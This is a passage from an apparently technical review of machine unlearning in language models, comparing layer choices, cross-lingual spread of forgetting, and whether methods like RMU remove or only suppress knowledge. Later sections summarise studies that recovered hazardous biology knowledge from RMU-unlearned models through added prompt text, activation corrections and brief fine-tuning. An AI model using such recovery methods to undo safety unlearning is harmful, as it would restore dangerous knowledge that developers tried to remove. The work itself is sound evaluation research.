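In Qwen, unlearning at layer 12, well outside the region, left 1.6% in chemistry, compared with 15.8% at the chosen layer, and lowered history and law by only 1.6 points more. Anyone concerned about dangerous knowledge would probably prefer layer 12. Layer 23, which represents the late layers in the summary, is inside the region, yet unlearning there left most of the chemistry knowledge intact. So in this model, the two scores did not identify the best layer or a group of layers that behave alike.

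In BLOOM, changing layer 2 or layer 5 gave nearly the same results. Changing layer 15, which is also in the region, preserved less history and law knowledge than changing layer 2. Fine-tuning had taught BLOOM so little (14% in chemistry, 8% in history and law) that a difference of a point or two is not meaningful. The clearest finding in both models is again that changing late layers causes little forgetting, although in Qwen the decline in forgetting is gradual and uneven.

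For all three models, the researchers report no run of RMU or SimNPO with every layer free to change, so it is unknown whether restricting these methods to one layer helped. They did compare their method with gradient ascent on all layers, which either left chemistry at 56% or cut history and law to 20%, depending on the learning rate. But gradient ascent also uses a different loss from RMU, so this comparison can't isolate the effect of restricting the layers.

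### Why did the late layers resist?

Li and colleagues tuned the training settings at the chosen layer and used the same ones at every other layer, which favours the chosen layer. They reply, without giving figures, that they also tried other learning rates, retain weights and numbers of steps, and that unlearning at the late layers failed under every configuration.

Their explanation is that earlier layers have already retrieved the answer by layer 30, so a change there can't erase it. This explains why the facts would survive inside the model, but not why the model still outputs them. In the toy model, damage to D leaves the fact in W but stops the answer from coming out. Likewise, if RMU had moved the states at layer 30 to its random vector, the last two layers would have received the same noise for every chemistry question, and the answers would have been lost regardless of where the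 facts were stored. But accuracy on history and law didn't change by a single point in any language, and accuracy on chemistry changed by at most 4 points. Most likely, training barely moved the states.

Dang, Pham and colleagues (2024), in *On Effects of Steering Latent Representation for Large Language Model Unlearning*, found a reason why this can happen. They applied RMU to each layer of Zephyr-7B from the third onwards, with c fixed at 6.5. The forget set was biology and cybersecurity text that could help someone do harm. RMU worked at layers 3 to 10 and failed from layer 11 onwards. Hidden states grow longer with depth, and in the later layers they were already longer than 6.5 before training. They stayed the same length during training, and the forgetting term of the loss never converged.

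They also added the same noise to hidden states at one point and measured how strongly each later layer reacted. Deeper layers reacted less. A given disturbance therefore has less effect in a late layer, and identical training settings don't produce equally strong interventions at different depths.

The proposed remedy, Adaptive RMU, makes the target several times as long as the original state. The table gives accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions, where guessing would score 25%.

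| Model | Before | Layer 7 | Layer 17 | Layer 21 | Layer 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 71.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% | 33.7% | 67.0% |
| Mistral-7B | 67.3% | 26.3% | 27.4% | 42.0% | 61.0% |
| Yi-6B | 64.8% | 26.1% | 30.3% | 41.0% | 40.5% |

With the longer target, unlearning worked at many middle layers where it had failed before. At layer 30 it still achieved little in Llama and Mistral, but in Yi accuracy fell by 24 points while general knowledge only slipped from 60.0% to 59.7%. The same Yi model lost almost nothing on cybersecurity. Changing a late layer can therefore block a good deal of knowledge in some models. Li and colleagues say they scaled their target to the typical length of hidden states, so a short target probably doesn't fully explain their failure at layer 30 either. A single layer may be unable to learn to write a large enough vector within 500 small training steps.

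The full results of Dang and colleagues also vary sharply between adjacent layers, so a result from any single layer is weak evidence on its own. In Yi, changing layer 7 or 9 brought the biology score down to 26%, but changing layer 8 left it at 63%. In Llama, changing layer 20 left the score at 61%, while changing the neighbouring layers left it at 41% and 34%. Li and colleagues give one figure for each of a handful of layers, so some of the contrasts in their tables could come from similar irregularities between individual layers.

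The choice of retain set can matter more than the choice of layer. In Zephyr, Adaptive RMU at layer 7 reduced biology accuracy from 63.7% to 23.7% when the retain set was Wikipedia text, but only to 62.6% when the retain set was harmless biology papers and code from the same sources as the forget set. With the same-source retain set, unlearning also failed at nearly every other layer, and at the two layers where it did remove biology knowledge, 6 and 10, the model also lost half of its general knowledge. Forgetting two TOFU authors while keeping 198 others is closer to this same-source case, because the authors are harder to tell apart than chemistry is from history and law. The layer results for chemistry may therefore not apply to it.

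### What other studies found

Nobody appears to have replicated the comparison of layers across languages. Bronec and Helcl (2026), in *Thesis Proposal*, plan to build a multilingual benchmark and to edit only the layers that contain the relevant knowledge, but they have not published results.

Skow and colleagues ran the closest thing to an independent test. They applied RMU to the eighth layer and found that forgetting carried over only partly when both question and answer were in another language. So choosing a layer near the one that worked for Llama doesn't guarantee that forgetting carries over. Their setting was harder, though, because they used one source language instead of three and their forget sets contained particular facts instead of a whole subject.

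Several studies have compared layers without comparing languages. Most agree that early layers are a poor choice, but they disagree about late ones:

- *Forgetting Only What Matters* (2026) lets unlearning update only selected layers of Llama-3.2-1B. On its forgetting score, where lower is better, updating the first four layers gave 4.80, one late layer gave 2.35, and four layers spread from the middle to the end gave 1.42. Updating the first four layers was also the most damaging to the model's other abilities.
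- *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) adds a loss on hidden states to NPO and SimNPO. On TOFU, it worked best in later layers, and earlier ones reduced performance.
- *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* (2025) applies RMU to the 11th, 22nd and 33rd layers of a model. The 33rd made training notably unstable, and the paper recommends middle layers.
- *Mr. Snuffleupagus at SemEval-2025 Task 4* (2025), an entry in an unlearning competition, also uses an adaptive form of RMU. Middle layers gave the best balance between forgetting and retention. Later layers made it harder to work out which texts the model had trained on, and this gave them the best overall score.

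Choosing a layer means different things in these papers. In *Forgetting Only What Matters*, the choice determines which weights may change. In *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning*, it determines which hidden states the loss is computed on. Changing weights at layer 5 can satisfy a loss on the hidden states at layer 25, so a preference for applying the loss to late layers is compatible with changes in early ones. When SimNPO updates only layer 9, a middle layer, its loss is still computed at the output.

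The studies also use different criteria for success. None of the four measures the effect on other languages, where RMU's changes to early layers did most of their damage. On the evidence so far, it is reasonable to avoid changing the last few layers, and also the first few when using RMU. There is much less support for a rule for choosing among the layers in between.

### The place of change and the place of knowledge

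It is tempting to conclude from the Llama results that the model keeps its chemistry around layers 9 to 16. But each layer works on what the layers before it have produced:

$$h_{\ell+1}=h_\ell+f_{\ell+1}(h_\ell;\theta_{\ell+1})$$

Changing the weights of layer 2 changes its output, and so the input to every later layer. If the facts are in the weights of layer 15, those weights can stay the same but receive inputs that no longer retrieve the facts. In the toy model, replacing a number in E_en makes the English question fail, although the fact is in W. Successful unlearning at layer 9 is no better evidence of where the facts are stored than success at layer 2, because every later layer also depends on layer 9's output, and the rule for choosing layer 9 relies on this dependence.

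Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested fact by fact the connection between where a model stores a fact and where editing it works. They took 652 facts that the model GPT-J knew, such as the city where the Space Needle stands. To locate each fact, they added noise to the subject's name, restored the original MLP outputs in five neighbouring layers at a time, and measured how much of the right answer's probability came back. They then edited different layers with ROME, a method that alters one MLP matrix, to replace the fact with a false one.

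Edits did not generally work better in the layers where restoring activations recovered more of the answer, which suggests that a fact need not be changed where it is stored. The correlation between recovery and editing success was close to zero for most layers and slightly negative (−0.13) for layer 6. The choice of layer alone accounted for 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the fact's estimated location raised this only to 94.8%. ROME scored 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, even for facts that seemed to be stored in other layers.

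Unlearning a fact is different from overwriting it, but Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?* In their controlled experiments, the assumption that one can remove knowledge effectively by finding and modifying particular parameters did not hold.

Both studies had to estimate where the knowledge was, and the estimates could be wrong. Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026), in *LACUNA*, avoided this problem by choosing the location in advance. They trained OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters on the personal details of six groups of invented people. Text about each group could update only its own randomly chosen 5% of the eligible weights, while ordinary text could update all of them. They then made the models unlearn three of the groups and checked which weights had changed.

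SimNPO made the 1-billion-parameter model forget e-mail addresses almost as well as plain gradient difference restricted to the correct weights. But SimNPO's changes hardly targeted those weights. On a scale where 0.5 means the changes are unrelated to the weights' location and 1 means a perfect match, SimNPO scored 0.515 and the restricted method scored 0.915.

The difference appeared when Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned the unlearned models on other people's details and then asked each question 200 times. More of the forgotten e-mail addresses came back after SimNPO than after the informed method, but the two did equally well for phone and driving-licence numbers. So a change in the wrong place can suppress a fact as effectively as one in the right place, but it may be easier to undo. *LACUNA* forces facts into small sets of weights, whereas ordinary training may spread them more widely.

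*Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) suggests changing the MLPs that look a fact up rather than the later components that extract it, because another method might still extract whatever remains in the hidden states. *KUDA* (2026) reports that unlearning works better in layers where MLPs have a strong causal effect on the answer than in layers where attention has the stronger effect. This seems to contradict Hase and colleagues, who found that layer depth predicted success in GPT-J and that the location of individual facts added almost nothing. But layers with strong MLP effects also lie at particular depths, so depth may also explain the *KUDA* result.

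### Late effects without late-only changes

Xiang et al. and Hong et al. found that when all layers can change, the effects of unlearning appear mainly in the late layers. But when only a late layer can change, unlearning mostly fails. These findings are compatible because the layer where states diverge need not be the layer whose weights changed.

A small change in an early layer can switch off a unit in a late layer. Suppose a late unit adds the two coordinates of a state, subtracts 3 and turns any negative result into 0. For the state (3, 1) it outputs 1, which supplies the answer. If new weights in an early layer change the state to (2, 1), the cosine similarity between the two states is 0.99, so comparing hidden states at this point would show almost no difference. But the late unit, whose own weights haven't changed, now outputs 0, so the answer disappears and the states diverge from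 there on.

The same reasoning applies to the restoration experiments, in which Hong and colleagues recovered most of the original output by restoring the MLP coefficients in the last two or three layers. A coefficient depends on the layer's incoming state as well as its weights, so changes in much earlier layers can alter it. There is also direct evidence of early changes, since Xiang and colleagues' models already showed a small average shift in the first layers. Freezing those layers rules out some of the changes that ordinary unlearning uses.

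Unlearning is harder when only a late layer may change. That layer must detect from the unchanged state that the question belongs to the forget set, and then outweigh an answer that earlier layers have already added to that state. The result for Yi suggests this is possible, but it requires a large change in few weights. Ordinary unlearning can begin the change in early layers and let later layers amplify it.

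Kim and colleagues instead conclude that any fixed layer will be too late for some facts and earlier than necessary for others, because they found that the answer forms at different depths for different inputs. Their method, TULIP, uses the logit lens to estimate, for each input, the layer where the answer has just formed. It then trains the model to remove the part of the hidden state that points towards the answer's row in the unembedding matrix. They report that the forgetting persists when questions are reworded or the model's weights are compressed, and that choosing the layer for each input also improves other methods.

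"Historical fiction" and its German equivalent have different rows in a multilingual model's unembedding matrix. Removing the direction of the English words could therefore leave the model able to give the answer in German, unless the shared representation happens to lie close to the English direction. A change at layer 9 might avoid this problem.

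## Can unlearning reach what languages share without choosing a layer?

Choosing a layer in advance is hard, and the rule that worked for Llama did poorly for Qwen. Two other approaches let every layer change. UNLEARN looks for the directions in the weights that produce a set of facts and subtracts them. Joint unlearning uses an ordinary loss but trains on the same facts in several languages at once, which aims to produce one shared change in the model instead of a separate change for each language.

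### Subtracting directions from the weights

Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, describe UNLEARN in three steps, the first of which finds weights that are enough to produce the facts. The method gives one layer a new, randomly initialised matrix, freezes the other layers and trains the matrix on the questions and answers the model should forget. It then does the same for every other layer. Each matrix T is the product of two thin matrices, so it can act along only a few directions.

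Some of these directions also serve material that the model should keep. UNLEARN therefore trains a second matrix on related tasks and subtracts the overlap. If v is one of the main directions of T, and w₁, w₂ and so on are those of the second matrix, the cleaned direction is

$$v'=v-\sum_j\frac{v\cdot w_j}{w_j\cdot w_j}\,w_j$$

For example, if v is (3, 4) and the related tasks use the single direction (1, 0), the overlap is (3, 0) and the cleaned direction is (0, 4).

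Finally, UNLEARN builds a matrix T′ from the cleaned directions and subtracts it from the layer's weights, along with some of the original T:

$$W'=W-\alpha T'-(1-\alpha)T$$

With α = 1, it subtracts only what is specific to the forget set. With a smaller α, it also removes part of the overlap, which makes the forgetting more aggressive. In the example, it subtracts (0.75, 4) when α = 0.75.

Whether this removes a fact or only suppresses it depends on the layer. In the toy model, subtracting the 3 from W would remove Montenegro's genre, while a subtraction from D would only suppress the answer. UNLEARN subtracts something from every layer, so it may do both. Because T starts from random numbers, it may also produce the facts in a different way from the original layer.

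### How far forgetting spreads from one language

The table gives Lizzo and Heck's results for Aya 23 after UNLEARN removed 10% of the TOFU authors in one language. Each cell gives TOFU's p-value, then the percentage of its original utility score that the model kept. Utility combines nine measures of what the model should still be able to do.

| Language of unlearning | English questions | Spanish questions | Italian questions | Hindi questions | Chinese questions |
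|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.315 (92%) | 0.248 (81%) | 0.263 (88%) | 0.040 (65%) | 0.046 (54%) |
| Spanish | 0.192 (74%) | 0.272 (89%) | 0.178 (83%) | 0.001 (42%) | <0.001 (31%) |
| Italian | 0.229 (94%) | 0.183 (87%) | 0.291 (96%) | 0.004 (35%) | <0.001 (47%) |
| Hindi | 0.008 (69%) | <0.001 (60%) | <0.001 (58%) | 0.194 (81%) | not tested |
| Chinese | <0.001 (57%) | <0.001 (49%) | <0.001 (42%) | not tested | 0.124 (81%) |

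A higher p-value is better, and Lizzo and Heck count any value above 0.1 as successful forgetting. Their October paper, *Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning*, confirms that the comparison is with a retain-only model.

Forgetting carried over among English, Spanish and Italian but mostly failed to carry over between these three and Hindi or Chinese. So UNLEARN doesn't necessarily find what all languages share when it has examples from only one of them. More worryingly, after unlearning in Spanish, the model kept only 31% of its utility in Chinese without properly forgetting the authors, since its answers on the test still differed clearly from those of a retain-only model. The overlap step may protect only the language in which it has examples, as the retain term did when RMU changed an early layer.

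Other methods did worse in these experiments. Unlearning in English with gradient difference lowered Llama 3's utility only from 0.623 to 0.587 in English, but from 0.592 to 0.048 in Spanish. With UNLEARN, Spanish utility was still 0.511. The collapse under gradient difference is surprising because Xiang and colleagues saw almost no damage to retained facts in other languages, though they used a different loss and had only two authors to forget. The baselines may therefore be unusually weak. UNLEARN's advantage in English also depends on the size of the forget set. When the set contained 1% or 5% of the authors, NPO had much higher p-values (0.79 and 0.63, against UNLEARN's 0.30 and 0.32), although it also did more damage.

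### The shared part and the remainder

Lizzo and Heck then separated out what the languages have in common. They ran the first step of UNLEARN in each language. In their plot of the resulting directions for Aya 23, the directions from different languages overlapped substantially. They took the overlapping part as the shared subspace. Each language's remainder is the part of its directions at right angles to that subspace.

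After the shared part was subtracted, the model passed the forgetting test in every language and kept good utility. Subtracting one language's remainder gave a high p-value on the test only in that language, where utility fell modestly, and had almost no effect elsewhere. Lizzo and Heck present both results in a chart without exact values, so it is hard to judge how clear the contrast is.

They conclude that the shared part is the main carrier of the facts and that each language's remainder adds a small component. The toy model suggests why subtracting such a small remainder still makes one language forget the facts. The English remainder may correspond to E_en or D_en, so subtracting it would block English's access to a fact that is still in W.

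The shared part may also contain more than facts, because T has to do everything that answering the questions requires, including recognising the author.

Finding the shared part isn't straightforward either. Suppose the English direction is (1, 1, 0) and the Spanish one is (1, 0, 1). Both use the first coordinate, but the two lines have no direction in common. Applying the overlap formula to the English direction gives (0.5, 1, −0.5), which still has half of the original value in the first coordinate. Any practical method needs a rule for how close two directions must be to count as shared, and the result may depend on that rule.

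The method also needs the forget set in every language whose overlap it calculates, so forgetting in "all languages" means all the languages that supplied examples. A stronger test would find the shared part using four languages, subtract it, and then question the model in a fifth.

### The October paper is not a replication

*Behavioral Forgetting Is Not Privacy in Machine Unlearning* reports the same contrast between shared and language-specific parts, but it has the same two authors as the January study and takes its charts from it. The two papers therefore count as one piece of evidence, and an independent group would need to repeat the experiment.

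The October paper adds a translation check, in which bilingual reviewers examined 400 examples per language and accepted between 93% (romanised Chinese) and 99% (Italian). Bad translations are therefore unlikely to explain the large gaps between languages, though they may explain some small ones.

Lizzo and Heck mainly argue that success on one set of questions is poor evidence of privacy. They call each way of getting at the same information an access path. They propose testing the original questions first, then changes that preserve the meaning, such as translation, and finally deliberate attempts at recovery, such as retraining. The experiment with the shared subspace reaches only the second of these levels, because it tested several languages but included no attempt to recover the facts.

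### Unlearning in several languages at once

Lizzo and Heck also applied UNLEARN jointly to every language except the one they tested. In Aya 23, the p-value for held-out Hindi was 0.201, compared with 0.040 after unlearning in English alone, and the model kept 79% of its utility in Hindi instead of 65%. But the joint set appears to include romanised Hindi, and unlearning in that alone gave a p-value of 0.178. Lizzo and Heck write that joint unlearning helped for every held-out language, although in Aya 23 the p-value for Spanish was lower after joint unlearning (0.165) than after unlearning in English alone (0.248).

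Xiang and colleagues found larger gains with DPO in the Qwen2.5-7B model that had learned the authors in all five languages. The table compares unlearning in three languages jointly with unlearning in each of the three separately. Each figure is the drop in a score that was between 92 and 100 before unlearning.

| Languages of joint unlearning | Held-out language | Largest fall from one language alone | Three separate falls added up | Fall after joint unlearning |
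|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, Chinese, Russian | German | 45 | 71 | 84 |
| English, Chinese, Russian | Turkish | 49 | 73 | 75 |
| English, German, Russian | Chinese | 8 | 23 | 68 |
| English, German, Russian | Turkish | 49 | 88 | 79 |
| English, German, Turkish | Chinese | 8 | 21 | 58 |
| English, German, Turkish | Russian | 21 | 51 | 63 |
| German, Chinese, Russian | English | 39 | 63 | 84 |
| German, Chinese, Russian | Turkish | 28 | 52 | 64 |

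In seven of the eight rows, joint unlearning had a larger effect than the three separate effects combined. The difference is most striking for Chinese, where unlearning in any one other language lowered the score by at most 8 points, but unlearning in three together lowered it by 58 or 68. The margins of error reach 21 points, so the smaller differences are unreliable.

Unlearning in two languages was not always enough to make a model forget in a third. In a model that had learned the authors in English, Chinese and Russian, joint unlearning in English and Chinese lowered the Russian score by only 16 points out of 87. In Gemma2-9B, adding Chinese and Russian to English made little difference for German and Turkish, partly because unlearning in English alone already lowered those scores by 70 and 76 points. Joint unlearning in all three languages lowered them by 80 and 79.

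Joint unlearning also involves more training. If each run made the same five passes through its forget set, a run with three languages made about three times as many weight updates as a run with one. Xiang and colleagues don't report an English-only run of the same length, so some of the gain could come from the extra updates.

Skow and colleagues deal with part of this problem by stopping each run as soon as the model has forgotten enough in the source languages. They taught each of nine models the TOFU facts in six languages, then used SimNPO to unlearn the facts in every set of one, two or three languages. Averaged over the nine models, the share of access left in the held-out languages was 82% with one source language, 59% with two and 36% with three. So more source languages still help when training stops at a similar level of forgetting, although reaching that level may take more updates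 in three languages than in one.

### Choosing the languages with COVER

Translating every deletion request into every language would be expensive, and a developer might have forget-set text in only a few languages. Skow and colleagues developed COVER to choose which languages to use. It needs translated retain-set examples and access to the model before unlearning.

COVER measures how well the model matches an example in source language s with its translation in target language t. For each pair of examples, it calculates the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the last prompt token, averaged over all layers. Let a(i, j) be this similarity between example i in the source language and example j in the target language. The margin for example i is

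$$\delta_{s\to t}(i)=a_{s,t}(i,i)-\max_{j\neq i}a_{s,t}(i,j)$$

Suppose an English question has a similarity of 0.82 with its Swahili translation and 0.77 with the closest unrelated Swahili question. The margin is the difference, 0.05. If the unrelated question scored 0.85 instead, the margin would be −0.03, meaning the English question is closer to the wrong Swahili question than to its translation. Unlike the two scores that Li and colleagues used to find a shared region, the margin directly compares a question with its own translation.

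The average margin over all examples, M, describes one pair of languages. To score a set of source languages, COVER takes the best margin available for each held-out language and averages these. Imagine choosing two out of English, Arabic, Hindi and Swahili, with these margins:

| Source | to Arabic | to Hindi | to Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Arabic | – | 0.07 | 0.02 |
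| Hindi | 0.03 | – | 0.01 |

English and Arabic together cover Hindi at 0.07 and Swahili at 0.05, for a score of 0.060. English and Hindi cover Arabic at 0.06 and Swahili at 0.05, for a score of 0.055. Of these two sets, COVER would choose English and Arabic, because Arabic covers Hindi better than English does, while Hindi adds nothing to what English covers.

A second version learns from earlier unlearning runs how to weigh six summaries of the margins, such as their average and their minimum. The table shows its results for two new sets of TOFU authors (A and B) in the models taught English, Arabic, Hausa, Hindi, Nepali and Swahili. Each figure is the percentage of access left in the three held-out languages, averaged over five training runs. For comparison, the table also gives the average over all 20 possible sets of three languages and the result of reusing the set that worked best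 for an earlier request.

| Model and request | Average of all 20 sets | COVER | Reduction | Best set from an earlier request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny Aya, A | 39.2 | 28.5 | 27.3% | 32.2 |
| Tiny Aya, B | 36.6 | 26.7 | 26.9% | 27.2 |
| Qwen3, A | 49.9 | 43.2 | 13.5% | 44.3 |
| Qwen3, B | 47.1 | 40.9 | 13.0% | 42.7 |
| Llama 3, A | 48.7 | 44.9 | 7.8% | 37.4 |
| Llama 3, B | 49.9 | 42.4 | 15.0% | 42.4 |

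The reductions range from 7.8% to 27.3%, so hidden states in the unchanged model help predict where forgetting will spread. But reusing an earlier set did much better for Llama's first request, and COVER's gain on that request varied between runs by more than its average size. For Tiny Aya and Qwen3, the learned version chose the same languages as the simple one.

The benefit was smaller on real news articles with human translations. COVER reduced the remaining access by 6.1% in Tiny Aya and 2.6% in Qwen3 when the prompt came from the beginning of an article, and by 2.0% and 0.9% when it came from the middle.

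The languages that work best as single sources don't necessarily make the best set. In the models taught English, Arabic, Japanese, Russian, Spanish and Chinese, Japanese was the worst single source for all three model families, but the best set of three in the same run always included it. This is possibly because Japanese is also hard to reach from other languages. If it is a source, forgetting no longer has to spread to it, so the average over the remaining languages would improve. That improvement would be useful to a developer, but it wouldn't show that forgetting in Japanese spreads well to other languages.

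### A shared store or a broader signal?

If joint unlearning only damaged each source language's access to a fact separately, it wouldn't affect a held-out language. The large falls in held-out languages therefore suggest that it changes something the languages share. As with unlearning in a single language, this could be either the fact or the model's response to the author.

A broader signal is at least as plausible for Xiang and colleagues' models, because DPO explicitly trains them to answer "I don't know". A model trained on an author's name only in Latin letters might tie the refusal to the spelling. Training on the name in several scripts would make spelling a poor cue, so the model would be more likely to use one that all languages share.

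The Chinese results don't fit this explanation well. English, German and Turkish all use the Latin script, but joint unlearning in these three still lowered the Chinese score by 58 points. Replacing Turkish with Russian, which adds a second script, increased the drop only to 68 points, a difference well within the margin of error. Mixing languages may be enough even when they share a script, or the longer training may matter more than the mix of languages or scripts.

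The 84-point fall in German would point to a signal if the model had a separate copy of each fact for each language, because deleting the English, Chinese and Russian copies would have left the German one available. If the model had a single copy shared by all languages, damage to it would explain the fall equally well.

Steering could help settle this. Xiang and colleagues' main steering experiments restored facts in models that had unlearned in one language. If one steering direction also restored the German and Turkish answers after joint unlearning in the other three languages, those facts must have survived. We can't assume they did, because Xu and colleagues found that more unlearning can change hidden states much more deeply.

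Even unlearning in every language that taught a fact may not be enough, as Hwang and colleagues' persistence scores showed.

### The cost of adding languages

When Xiang and colleagues unlearned jointly in three languages or all five, scores on the 198 retained authors fell by only 1 or 2 points in each language. The retain term covered all the unlearning languages, and the model had just two authors to forget.

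Skow and colleagues' forget set was ten times as large, and the drawbacks were more visible. The table shows averages over the same nine models. A fact counts as leaked if the model's written answer fully discloses it, and the last column shows how much the probability of correct answers about retained facts fell.

| Languages of unlearning | Fully leaked | Gibberish answers | Loss on retained facts |
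|---|---|---|---|
| English only | 55.3% | 3.1% | 12.9 points |
| Best set of three | 19.6% | 12.9% | 10.5 points |
| All six | 13.7% | 16.9% | 13.0 points |

Using all the languages damaged retained facts practically as much as using English alone. Skow and colleagues argue that it does more damage, but this was true only in comparison with the best set of three languages, which they had selected partly for doing little damage. The clearer harm is that gibberish became more than five times as common in answers about the forgotten authors, so some of the apparent forgetting may be a failure to write a readable answer.

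Giving some source languages more weight than others can increase gibberish. Skow and colleagues set the weights by how closely the directions of the languages' training gradients matched. In Llama, this reduced full leakage from 31.8% to 26.3% but raised gibberish from 5.7% to 18.5%. In Qwen, with English, Arabic and Chinese as the source languages, the same technique reduced leakage from 34.4% to 25.7% without increasing gibberish.

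## Does forgetting in the middle layers remove the fact or only block it?

After a change to one middle layer, Llama-3.1-8B began answering chemistry questions incorrectly in all seven languages. Li and colleagues conclude that the change removed the knowledge rather than suppressing it. Wrong answers alone couldn't show this, so they also used the logit lens to measure the probability the model's hidden states assigned to the right answer. In English, this probability fell from 29.4% to 1.5%, which they take as evidence of "genuine knowledge removal". But it was already 23.0% in the original Llama, before they fine-tuned it on these questions.

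### What a reading of 1.5% means

The table gives the lens readings for English and Hindi, a held-out language.

| Model | Chemistry, English | Chemistry, Hindi | History and law, English | History and law, Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 23.0% | 21.9% | 22.4% | 25.1% |
| After fine-tuning | 29.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 30.1% |
| RMU at layer 2 | 1.4% | 0.5% | 31.7% | 3.5% |
| RMU at layer 9 | 1.5% | 1.2% | 32.2% | 29.6% |
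| RMU at layer 16 | 2.4% | 1.1% | 32.3% | 29.8% |
| RMU at layer 30 | 29.4% | 25.4% | 32.3% | 30.0% |

A model that can't pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question can still put most of its probability on the four options. If it spreads that probability evenly, the right option gets a little under 25%, which is about what the original Llama gave it. At 23% each, the four options would take up 92% of the probability, but at the unlearned model's 1.5% each, they would take up only 6%. So the unlearned model can probably no longer identify what kind of answer the question calls for, let alone which option is right. (This assumes that the lens scored the option letters, which Li and colleagues don't specify.) This is an expected effect of RMU, which replaces the state for a chemistry question with something close to random noise.

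The chemistry readings are almost the same after a change to layer 2 as after a change to layer 9, but Li and colleagues describe the first result as damage and the second as removal. They base the distinction on the other two subjects, where the Hindi reading collapsed only after the change to layer 2. This shows that disruption at layer 9 is more selective, but it doesn't show that the change there removed the chemistry knowledge rather than disrupting it.

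The lens reading is also insensitive to large changes in what the model can do. Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the English chemistry questions from 12% to 86% but raised the reading by only 6 points. The change to layer 2 cut English accuracy in history and law from 84% to 63%, while the reading moved by less than a point.

It is also unclear which layers the readings come from. Li and colleagues say they took readings after layer 9 and after the last layer, but they publish only one figure per model. Changing layer 16 lowered the English reading to 2.4%, and since that change doesn't affect the output of layer 9, the figure can't come from layer 9 alone. If the figures come mostly from late layers, they add little to what the model's answers already showed.

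A better standard would be a Llama fine-tuned on history and law alone. Its chemistry reading would probably be between 23% and 29%, since it would have learned the form of the answers from fine-tuning but its chemistry only from pretraining. If an unlearned model matched this one in every language, on individual questions as well as on average, the readings would show no trace of the chemistry fine-tuning. That still would not prove that the chemistry had been removed, because a signal that happened to even out the four options would produce the same match. A reading far below the standard is also a problem, because it makes chemistry stand out from other subjects, and anyone comparing them could work out what the developer had tried to hide.

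### One changed layer and 31 unchanged ones

The experiment's design gives another reason for doubt. Li and colleagues changed one layer at a time and froze the others, so the model with a changed layer 9 still has its original layer 16, and vice versa.

For any one chemistry fact, at least one of the two changes, to layer 9 or to layer 16, stopped the model from using weights that still held some or all of the information. If the fact is stored entirely in layer 9, the change to layer 16 left it in place, even though the model stopped giving the answer. If it is stored entirely in layer 16, the change to layer 9 left it in place. If it is spread over many layers, both models kept most of it.

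This could still count as removal in practice if the only way to make those weights useful again were to relearn the subject. Several tests can help check this, and most give clearer evidence when a model fails than when it passes.

| Test | Result that suggests the fact remains | Why a pass doesn't prove removal |
|---|---|---|
| Reading hidden states | The right answer is readable although the model doesn't give it | The weights may hold a fact that the question no longer retrieves |
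| Comparison with a retain-only model | The right answer is more likely than in that model | A block can imitate ignorance on the tested questions |
| Brief further training on other material | Facts return to a greater extent than the training itself can explain | The training may have been too short or of the wrong kind |
| Questions in held-out languages | One language still gives access above the retain-only level | A single block can cover every language |
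| Cancelling a signal in the hidden states | Facts return although the weights stay the same | The block may consist of more than the cancelled signal |

Further training is a powerful test, but its results are easy to misread because it can teach a model the answers again. Feng, Xu and colleagues (2025) show in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* that this can happen even when the training text is about other people. They wrote 2,000 multiple-choice questions about the fictional authors in TOFU. They then fine-tuned Phi-1.5, a model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of these authors, and it also did significantly better on questions about others. Since the authors are unrelated, the model must have picked up regularities in how the questions and answers were written. A model that seems to remember a forgotten author after training on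 the retained ones may also have learned such regularities.

Giving a retain-only model the same training would correct for this:

$$\text{excess recovery}=a_{\text{unlearned}}-a_{\text{retain-only}}$$

Both values of a are accuracies on the forget set after the extra training. If the unlearned model reaches 60% and the retain-only model reaches 35%, the extra training alone can account for 35 points. The other 25 points suggest that information survived the unlearning.

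### Knowledge that returned after RMU

Li and colleagues cite Łucki, Wei and colleagues (2024), *An Adversarial Perspective on Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, as a source for their lens test, but that study's results are a reason not to rely on the test. Łucki and colleagues examined English-language models that had unlearned hazardous knowledge through RMU or NPO, and one trained with DPO to refuse. RMU had reduced accuracy on multiple-choice biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%. The logit lens reached only 31.8% at the best layer, compared with 66.2% before unlearning. The best layer gave 38.6% for NPO and 48.2% for DPO, so RMU appeared to have removed the most knowledge.

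Most of what RMU had hidden was recoverable. One test, which changed neither the weights nor the questions, brought accuracy back to 64.7% after RMU, compared with 50.7% after DPO and 45.1% after NPO. It applied the same correction to every question, so it could hardly have supplied more than a thousand separate answers. Brief further training on material that didn't contain the answers also restored most of the lost accuracy. The lens can detect only what a model has retrieved, so if RMU prevents retrieval, the lens will detect nothing even if the weights still hold the facts.

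Feng and colleagues dispute how much can be concluded from recovery tests like these. One such test, which adds specially chosen text to the prompt, raised the RMU model's accuracy to about 54%. They estimate that this text could hold about 1,500 bits, slightly more than it would take to encode that many correct answers. They also used added text to raise accuracy from 39.9% to 53.8% in a different small model, which had never undergone unlearning and so had nothing to recover.

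Scores also depend on the answer format. With the added text, the RMU model scored 53.9% when Feng and colleagues took the most probable option letter as its answer, but only 26.3% when it had to write the answer out. After further training, models also recovered better on letters than on the text of the answers, especially those that had unlearned with NPO.

These are good reasons to distrust the prompt test. They are weaker objections to the test that changed neither the weights nor the questions, although that test also scored only the answer letters. Some of the biology knowledge almost certainly survived RMU, but the models may not have regained the ability to explain it in their own words.

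The original RMU changes three neighbouring layers, so these results already concern a model changed only at a limited depth. Li and colleagues changed a single layer in a different model, after first teaching it the questions. Their version might be more durable, but nothing they report suggests that it is.

### Recovery in more than one language

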